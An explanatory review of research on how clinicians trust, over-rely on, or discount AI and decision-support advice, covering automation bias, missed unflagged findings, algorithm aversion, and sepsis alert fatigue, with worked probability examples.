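Professionals' doubts may not protect them from bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained points for correct decisions and lost points for incorrect ones.

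The participants accepted 84 per cent of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), although they were sensitive to something amiss in the wrong ones. Before learning the answer, they had trusted these less than the right ones, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale.

Although trust was lower, it was not necessarily low. The first wrong recommendation received an average trust rating of about 3.5, not far below the middle of the scale, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Those 28 may have been the participants who trusted it most. The study can't rule this out because it compares average trust with overall acceptance and doesn't examine how each participant's trust affected her decision. The trust score also included a question about how likely participants were to act on the recommendation, so it partly measured acceptance.

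The participants did not give their own diagnosis first, so nobody knows how many of the 374 errors they would have made alone. Most participants were nurses, whose work doesn't usually include such diagnoses, and the researchers could not verify their professions. The study also provides little evidence about time pressure. The half of the participants who had only 45 seconds per case accepted wrong recommendations at almost the same rate as the others (50.5 and 49.5 per cent), but the two groups read different cases.

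People may also notice that advice has influenced them without knowing whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change. A student who senses that the chatbot has changed her mind therefore has a reason to look again, but she cannot tell from that feeling which answer to keep.

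### Physicians trained to question a language model

Training in how language models fail might protect doctors better than unease does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o (a model OpenAI released in 2024) as well as conventional reference works.

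The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

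The physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

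These averages understate the effect of the errors, because only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained any. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. Some physicians may also never have read the errors. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarizes research for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

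The trial is good evidence that flawed recommendations led to worse diagnoses than sound ones, even among doctors who had been trained to question recommendations and were free to ignore them. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's team then tested whether a prompt could reduce the bias.

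### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from humans also misleads doctors. A resident who hears a confident but mistaken diagnosis from a senior colleague may also stop looking for alternatives. If so, the trial may have measured a general tendency to accept plausible advice, and calling it automation bias wrongly blames automation.

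The trial can't settle this because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, included only two groups, and both received AI advice. Separating the explanations would require three more groups.

| Advice | Presented as coming from | Included in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | No |
| Sound | AI | Yes |
| Flawed | AI | Yes |
| Sound | Human colleague | No |
| Flawed | Human colleague | No |

The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice did harm or merely failed to help. The flawed advice made physicians worse if they would have scored about 85 per cent on these cases unaided, but if they would have scored about 73 per cent, it made no difference on average and the sound advice made them better. Dratsch's mammography experiment has the same limitation.

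The groups told that their advice came from a colleague would have to read the same words as the groups told that it came from an AI. Suppose flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points compared with sound advice, whichever source the physicians believed it came from. Anchoring would then be enough to explain the result, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that nothing in it is peculiar to machines. If the loss were 14 points when the advice was attributed to an AI but only 5 when it was attributed to a colleague, physicians would be deferring to the AI in particular.

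Even then, one would need to compare each group with the physicians who had no advice. Physicians who follow an AI more readily than a colleague will gain more from its correct advice and lose more from its wrong advice. The AI label would reveal a bias specific to automation if it increased physicians' acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of correct advice.

The objection does not make the errors less harmful to patients, but it affects the choice of remedy. Teaching doctors how language models go wrong would do little for those who are too easily swayed by any confident advice.

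### Missing what an aid does not flag

In all of these studies except the flight and prescribing simulations, participants saw a wrong answer that they could have questioned. Users have no such answer to question when an aid fails to detect a problem.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that measured how much people miss in this way. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, and the experimenters warned them that it was sometimes wrong.

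The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these six, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and the students followed 65 per cent of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Skitka's report to NASA has enough figures to work out how much the aid helped and hurt its users overall. The last figure in the row for wrong directives is calculated by subtraction from the total.

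| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants without the aid outperformed those with it only on the 12 events on which the aid failed, a qualification that the published paper's abstract omits. A less reliable aid would have stopped helping the students who had it once it failed on about 20 per cent of events, assuming that they responded to it in the same way and that its failures were still divided equally between silence and wrong directives.

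Students with the aid were no better than the others at following the target with the joystick, and they reported the same effort and difficulty, so they were not neglecting the gauges to do better at another task. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka explained automation bias to some participants and told them how to avoid it. They followed an average of 2.6 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A person who remembers the warning can check a directive when it appears, but she has to watch the gauges constantly to catch an unannounced event.

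Lyell's medical students also missed the dangerous drug more often when the system failed to flag it (77.8 per cent of cases) than when they worked without alerts (49.1 per cent). With a correct alert, they missed it in 8.3 per cent of cases.

Silence may not be the only reason for that increase, because whenever the system missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alert about a safe one. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. The study could have isolated the effect of silence by including cases in which the system raised no alerts but the students believed it was checking.

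Even so, if the students responded to a system's hits and misses as they did in the experiment, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with it than without it, as long as it flagged more than about 41 per cent of them. That figure does not account for the necessary drugs they withheld because of false alerts. Lyell and colleagues also warn that people rely more heavily on highly accurate automation, and so are less able to detect its rare failures.

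Clinicians who read images make similar errors. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, though the evidence again comes from small or non-randomized studies.

### When a missing alert is reassuring

People may miss unflagged problems because they have stopped looking, or because they look but take the missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the second tendency "AI Omission Trust" and define it as treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence of safety, regardless of how often the system misses problems. They expect it to grow as people trust a system more, and to be strongest when doctors are busy and welcome a reason to stop searching. They have illustrated this hypothesis with invented cases but have not yet tested it.

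One of their cases is an AI that finds 95 per cent of the nodules on chest X-rays. A radiologist is not irrational to feel reassured when this AI flags nothing, because that is evidence that the image has no nodule. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a nodule. The AI will flag 190 and miss 10, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged images contains a nodule, compared with 1 in 50 of all the images.

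How many nodules she misses depends on whether she then stops looking. Suppose she would find 80 per cent of nodules on her own and accepts every correct flag. If she reads the unflagged images as carefully as ever, she will find 8 of the 10 nodules that the AI missed, or fewer if those are also hard for people to see. If she doesn't check the unflagged images at all, she will miss all 10, which is still far fewer than the 40 she would miss without the AI. But if the AI found only 60 per cent of nodules, the same habit would make her miss 80, twice as many as on her own. Skipping unflagged images is therefore most dangerous when a radiologist overestimates how much the AI detects.

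Karraz and Shahin argue that a common safeguard, asking doctors to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, cannot protect against this tendency because there is no point at which to apply it when the AI flags nothing. This is true in their example, where the hospital requires an independent reading only for images that the AI has flagged. A hospital could instead require an independent reading of every image before showing any AI result, though that would take more of the radiologists' time.

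An experiment could separate reassurance from inattention by comparing an AI that displays "no findings" with one that displays nothing unless it finds something. If radiologists take the AI's silence as evidence that a scan is normal, they should miss more abnormalities when it displays the explicit message. If they are just less watchful because an aid is running, the message should make little difference.

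Errors from trusting an aid's silence are harder to trace than errors from following its advice. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the hospital's records contain that recommendation. But Karraz and Shahin point out that when she misses a nodule the AI also missed, the incident looks like her own oversight. To find such cases, a hospital would have to review missed diagnoses and check which ones the AI was expected to flag.

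## Why professionals discount correct advice

A professional who disagrees with an aid has to weigh her own judgement against its advice. The endoscopists in the Barrett's trial rejected 154 of the 240 pieces of correct advice that could have fixed their errors. But they could not know which advice was correct, so some of those rejections may have been reasonable, depending on how much weight the aid's advice deserved.

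### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the patient has pneumonia. An AI then flags the image. It flags 80 per cent of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the others, so a flag is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia. Statisticians call this factor of four the likelihood ratio.

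To combine the flag with her own estimate, the radiologist converts the estimate to odds, which are the chance that the patient has pneumonia divided by the chance that he does not. A 20 per cent chance gives odds of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. Researchers usually write this rule with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

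log odds after the advice = log odds before the advice + log likelihood ratio of the advice

The more accurate a source is, the more weight it should get. If the AI flagged 95 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 5 per cent of those without it, the likelihood ratio would be 19, and a flag would raise her estimate from 20 to 83 per cent. Her starting estimate has to be accurate too. If 40 of every 100 patients whom she puts at 20 per cent turn out to have pneumonia, she should start from 40 per cent, and the original AI's flag should raise her estimate to 73 per cent.

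This calculation assumes that her judgement and the flag are separate pieces of evidence, but both come from the same X-ray. If one faint shadow led her to say 20 per cent and also set off the AI, she would be counting the shadow twice. The correct likelihood ratio compares only X-rays that look to her like this one. The AI might flag 60 per cent of those with pneumonia and 40 per cent of those without. The ratio is then 1.5, and her estimate should rise only to 27 per cent.

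Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which people depart from this rule. They may give the advice too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect, or they may treat overlapping evidence as independent. To measure the first error, the researchers multiply each term of the formula by a weight:

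log odds after the advice = *d* × log odds before the advice + *b* × log likelihood ratio of the advice

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has weights *d* and *b* both equal to 1. The radiologists in the experiment had an estimated *d* of 0.88 and *b* of 0.26. The next table shows the effect of these errors in the invented pneumonia case.

| How the radiologist uses the flag | *d* | *b* | Likelihood ratio she assumes | Final estimate |
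|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Gives it too little weight | 1 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 22% |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Makes both errors, as estimated | 0.88 | 0.26 | 4 | 30% |

The errors nearly cancel in the last row only because of the numbers in this example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only error is to give the aid too little weight still makes better decisions with it than without it. Her judgment moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes her decision, it changes it to the one that correct reasoning would have reached. But someone who ignores the overlap can make worse decisions than if she had never seen the advice.

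### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read past chest X-rays from Stanford's health system, sometimes with an AI's probability for each abnormality and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. For each condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. The main results cover two broad categories of abnormality.

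The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers used readings from 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's own unaided ones. They used it to estimate how much the AI's prediction added to what the radiologist already knew, which they could compare with how far she changed her own estimate. They then fitted several versions of the weighted formula. The version in which radiologists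 treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own had a misfit score of 3.25, far better than the 29 and 32 for the versions in which they allow for the overlap.

Ignoring the overlap can even lead someone to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain abnormality, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts this patient's chance at 50 per cent, and the AI displays 30. If the AI usually displays much more than 30 when such a shadow is due to disease, its 30 is a reason to lower her estimate, because she has already counted the shadow. A radiologist who overlooked this and had the estimated weights would take 30 per cent as evidence of disease, since it is three times the usual rate, and raise her estimate to 59.

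The radiologists made this kind of error on average. When the AI displayed a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their estimates, although the researchers' model implies they should have lowered them. The next table sorts their assessments by how the AI's prediction looked on its own, compared with what it added. Error is the distance in percentage points between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

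| The AI's prediction, taken alone | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI | Estimated change if used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked weaker than it was | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Looked stronger than it was | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Pointed the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. Correct use of the AI would have cut the error by nearly 8 points, from an average of about 22. So the flat average does not mean that the AI could not have helped or that the radiologists ignored it.

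The weights describe how the radiologists used the evidence but don't explain why. A radiologist who wrongly believed that the AI was inaccurate would also show a low *b*, even if she combined the evidence correctly given that belief. But in a survey at the end, only 16 per cent of the participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. The estimates are also averages across radiologists who differed widely, 48 per cent of whom improved with the AI. The researchers had not registered this modelling in advance, which leaves more room for chance in the choice of model.

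If radiologists use an AI this way, showing them its predictions is often a poor way to use it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to let the AI decide some cases alone and send most of the others to radiologists who do not see its prediction.

### Dermatologists who hardly moved

Küper and colleagues found that an AI's advice influenced dermatologists even less. The 223 dermatologists had 15 years of experience on average, and most had answered an email to members of the German dermatologists' association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

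The dermatologists followed correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (a relative AI reliance of 10.0 per cent) and rejected incorrect advice in 487 of 569 (a relative self-reliance of 85.6 per cent). Their accuracy rose from 64 to 65 per cent, but it would have been 79 per cent if they had followed the AI every time.

By these figures, the dermatologists followed bad advice more readily (14.4 per cent) than good advice (10.0 per cent), but the scoring may explain the difference. Answers between 41 and 60 always counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 38 to 45 on a benign lesion therefore counted as following bad advice, although she still leaned toward benign. If she moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion after the AI displayed 80, she counted as rejecting good advice, although she had moved more than halfway to the AI's answer. The weight of advice, which does not depend on these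 cut-offs, was very low, at about 0.1, and slightly higher for right advice than for wrong.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. The effect through trust was small, lowering the weight of advice by roughly 0.001 for each year of experience. Over 30 years that would come to about 0.03, which is still noticeable when the average is 0.1. Experience did not justify this lower reliance on these photographs, because it did not make the dermatologists' own judgements noticeably more accurate. Before they saw the AI, those with more than five years of experience were right in 64.1 per cent of cases, and those with less were right in 63.5 per cent. Experience may count for more in a clinic, where they can examine the patient.

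Dermatologists who trusted the AI more took more of its advice, both good and bad. But trust explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Küper and colleagues had expected trust to matter less when people were confident in their first answer, but found no sign of this. They inferred confidence from how close an answer was to either end of the scale. This measure is rough, because a cautious person may avoid the ends even when she is sure.

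People who knew the AI's accuracy made so little use of its advice because they didn't know their own accuracy. A dermatologist who believes she is right 90 per cent of the time has good reason to discount an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. If she is actually right 64 per cent of the time, her mistake is overestimating her own accuracy.

### Caution about algorithms in particular

Neither experiment included advice from a colleague, so neither shows that people discount an algorithm's advice more than a colleague's. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. Participants judged whether X-rays showed a broken bone, and each image came with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. They took longer to respond when they thought the advice was an algorithm's.

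The researchers analysed the delay with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until the total for one reaches a threshold, and then responds. A person may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly or because she has set a high threshold. Both make responses slower, but slow accumulation reduces accuracy while a higher threshold increases it, so response times and errors together can distinguish the two.

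In the fitted models, participants needed more evidence before deciding when the advice came from an algorithm. The source of the advice did not affect how quickly evidence built up or how far participants leaned toward one answer at the start. The pattern held whether the human advisers were presented as lay people or, in a second experiment, as expert radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious with algorithms but do not regard them as less reliable.

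If that is right, showing professionals better accuracy figures may not remove their hesitation, since they did not doubt the accuracy. But hesitation need not lead to rejection, because someone who deliberates longer may well accept more good advice. A high threshold would lead to rejection mainly if the professional ran out of time and fell back on her own first answer.

### Seeing an algorithm err

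Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments had a narrower result than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and their own or another participant's. Those who saw the algorithm err chose it less often, although it was more accurate on average, and were more tolerant of human mistakes. Participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human.

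An error is a legitimate reason to think less of an algorithm, especially for someone who expected it to be perfect. The participants went wrong by holding the algorithm to a stricter standard than they held the person who would replace it.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it was the average guess of other people. Participants also relied more on algorithms when they forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to rely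 more on advice from people.

Even the weight of 0.45 was probably too low. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a person who receives one stranger's estimate should generally average it with her own, giving it a weight of 0.5, but that people usually move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards it. The advice in their experiment pooled the guesses of 415 people, so it deserved more weight than one stranger's estimate. Because people tend to discount any advice, researchers who compare an algorithm only with a participant's own judgement can mistake this general habit for aversion to algorithms.

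The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, removed the participant's own forecast from the comparison. They gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts for a management decision, either two from people or one from a person and one from an algorithm, and asked them to use both in preparing their own. The practitioners showed very little aversion to the algorithm. The authors suggest that much of the aversion in earlier experiments came from asking people to give up a forecast they had put effort into. However, the practitioners were more likely to notice that a forecaster had the better record when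 it was human, and an algorithm had to be ahead by much more before they saw it as better.

These results fit together fairly well. People tend to accept an algorithm's advice if the alternative is another person's advice rather than their own judgment, they have not seen the algorithm fail, and they have no special expertise. But the typical professional with a decision aid has often formed her own view of the case, has seen the aid make mistakes, and has years of training. So studies in which lay people favor algorithms are a poor guide to how a radiologist will behave.

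Professionals may also reject an algorithm's advice because they underestimate how well it performs or because they dislike using algorithms. Evidence of accuracy would address only the mistaken belief. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) built a model to separate the two causes, but found no aversion in an online experiment where people evaluated answers to economic questions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers without clear evidence about who performs better. Either a mistaken belief or a dislike of algorithms could explain that preference.

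### Overconfidence or better information

Two radiologists may reject the same AI flag when only one has a good reason to. Suppose both put a patient's chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent, the AI flags the image, and both stay at 20. The first knows that the patient has an old surgical scar in that part of the lung, and that the AI flags such scars whether or not there is pneumonia. The flag's likelihood ratio for this patient is therefore 1, so she is right to ignore it. The second knows neither of these things and ignores the flag because she believes she reads X-rays better than software does.

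Radiologists have useful information that an AI lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the likelier explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Among patients with similar AI probabilities, radiologists working without the AI also gave higher estimates to those who had the abnormality. Caseworkers, too, often know things about a family that a risk score leaves out.

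But such information justifies departing from an aid only when it conflicts with the aid's advice. In the formula, it is part of the log odds before the advice, so it is no reason to give the advice less weight in every case. The radiologists' knowledge of their patients therefore cannot justify their weight of 0.26, because the researchers had already counted that knowledge as part of the radiologists' own assessment.

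Professionals can use their confidence to judge when to reject an aid only if it matches their accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) compares the two in data from the same 227 radiologists, using each radiologist's average confidence and accuracy without the AI on 15 findings instead of the two main categories. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy by one standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about half a percentage point more from the AI, a difference about as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, as one would expect, because they had more errors to correct.

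These are associations, so they do not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use an AI. They also do not show that overconfidence in particular is the problem, because Martin's measure treats too much and too little confidence alike. When he used a measure that distinguishes them, the more overconfident radiologists still gained less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

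Records from ordinary practice rarely show which overrides were justified. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 per cent of follow-up scans within 30 days of such an override, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

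At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. If most of the early rejections were justified, either the AI had improved or the radiologists had begun to accept its false alarms. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Better information about patients could hardly explain so wide a gap unless they were reading very different scans, so at least some of them were probably trusting the AI too much or too little.

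## How false and repeated alerts make an aid seem counterproductive

Even accurate software gives mostly false warnings if the condition it looks for is rare. A doctor who receives them may decide that the software wastes her time. Whether she is right depends on how much the true warnings add to what she already knows and how much time the false ones take.

### Why most warnings about a rare condition are false

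Suppose software monitors 1,000 patients for a dangerous complication that affects 2 per cent of them. It flags 80 per cent of the patients who have the complication (its sensitivity) and gives no warning for 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity).

- Of the 20 patients with the complication, the software flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 patients without it, the software flags 98.

The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are true:

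16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14 per cent

The doctor therefore gets about six false warnings for each true one, but she would be mistaken to conclude that the warnings are uninformative. Only 4 of the 886 patients without a warning have the complication, so a flagged patient is about 31 times as likely to have it as an unflagged one.

Suppose she needs five minutes to check each warning. Checking all 114 takes 9.5 hours, or 36 minutes for each true warning. She would probably have noticed some of the 16 patients without the warnings. If she would have noticed 12, the warnings help her find only four more, and she spends more than two hours checking warnings for each of those four.

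A doctor can reasonably ignore the warnings if finding one more patient who needs treatment is worth less than the time spent checking. That is probably true if the complication is a passing rash. If the complication can kill overnight, ignoring the warnings saves her 9.5 hours but leaves four patients without treatment they needed. Checking also takes time from other patients, so a doctor on an understaffed ward may have good reason to skip warnings that a colleague with more time should check.

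The answer also depends on how common the complication is where she works. In the next table, only that rate changes, while the software and the five minutes stay the same.

| Patients with the complication (per 1,000) | True warnings | False warnings | Positive predictive value | Checking time per true warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 99.8 | 1.6% | 5 hours 17 minutes |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 36 minutes |
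| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 11 minutes |

A doctor on a general ward may therefore find the software counterproductive while a colleague in intensive care finds it useful, and both may be right.

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is uncommon even among hospital patients but often fatal, so hospitals have reason to tolerate many false warnings. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of a widely used patient-record system and gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

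In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing staff the scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of stays. At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 87.6 per cent. Its positive predictive value was 14.5 per cent, almost the same as in the invented example.

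That figure counts each stay once, but staff may get several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4 per cent of alerts were true. The eight-hour limit may make the model look worse than it is, because an alert counts as false if the patient develops sepsis the next day.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the same version in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had adjusted it to their own patients. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that were true) ranged from 13 to 26 per cent per encounter. It was lowest at the University of Michigan, where 4.1 per cent of the patients studied had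 sepsis and the specificity was 83 per cent. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was rarest, at 1.8 per cent, but 20 per cent of warnings were true because the specificity was 96 per cent.

Some of the true warnings came early enough that they could have helped. Wong and colleagues also compared the timing of the model's warnings with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. When the model's warning came first, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead, depending on the health system.

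*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) reports that a hospital's sepsis alert went off for 34.3 per cent of the children, while 5.9 per cent had confirmed sepsis. The alert's accuracy score was 0.49, no better than guessing, which would score 0.5, so doctors lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The clinicians' own suspicion scored 0.62.

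Staff would struggle to distinguish these two systems by experience, because both give mostly false warnings. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainee doctors find their sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Although such complaints are good evidence that the alerts are a burden, they only weakly support the conclusion that the alerts have no benefit.

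### What interruptions cost

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large academic health system where staff treating inpatients received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, which took up about 71 hours of their time.

That is less than five seconds per alert, which is long enough to close a box but not to look anything up. If staff spent five minutes checking each alert, they would need about 4,400 hours a month. The measured time is low because staff mostly do not check the alerts. It also leaves out any harm to the task the alert interrupts.

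A few kinds of alert can account for much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an institution where 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert appeared 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023. Eleven of these kinds produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95 per cent of the time and the others about 75 per cent.

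### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings, attributed to the warnings' number, repetition or low relevance. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations for it. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. If so, clinicians who receive more alerts should accept a smaller share of them. The other is desensitisation, in which people get used to an alert after seeing it many times. The response to a new alert should then start high and fall as the alert is repeated.

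Ancker and colleagues tested both using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, on topics such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The next table compares the share of reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

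| Measure | Median | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Drug alerts per visit | 0.7 | 22.7% | 19.8% |

After statistical adjustment, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower chance of acceptance, so an acceptance rate of 20 per cent would fall to 14. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient within a year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10 per cent lower chance of acceptance. The number of visits made no difference, so being busy in general did not seem to matter.

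These results are consistent with overload but do not establish it. Clinicians with more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. Ancker and colleagues suggest that those clinicians' patients may have differed, for example by taking more medicines. Differences between patients could also explain the main result. Low acceptance could also cause repetition. A reminder about an overdue vaccination presumably reappears until someone gives the vaccination, so a clinician who ignores reminders for any reason will see more of them.

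A clinician who overrides a repeated reminder may also just be repeating an earlier decision. Clinicians overrode 87.9 per cent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9 per cent when they had accepted it.

The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, which left little room for any further fall.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six reminders from the month the clinics introduced them. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, had high acceptance at first and then a drop. Acceptance probably dropped because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

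Six reminders are few, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have grown used to reminders before the new ones arrived. If so, their response to a new one would have been low from the start.

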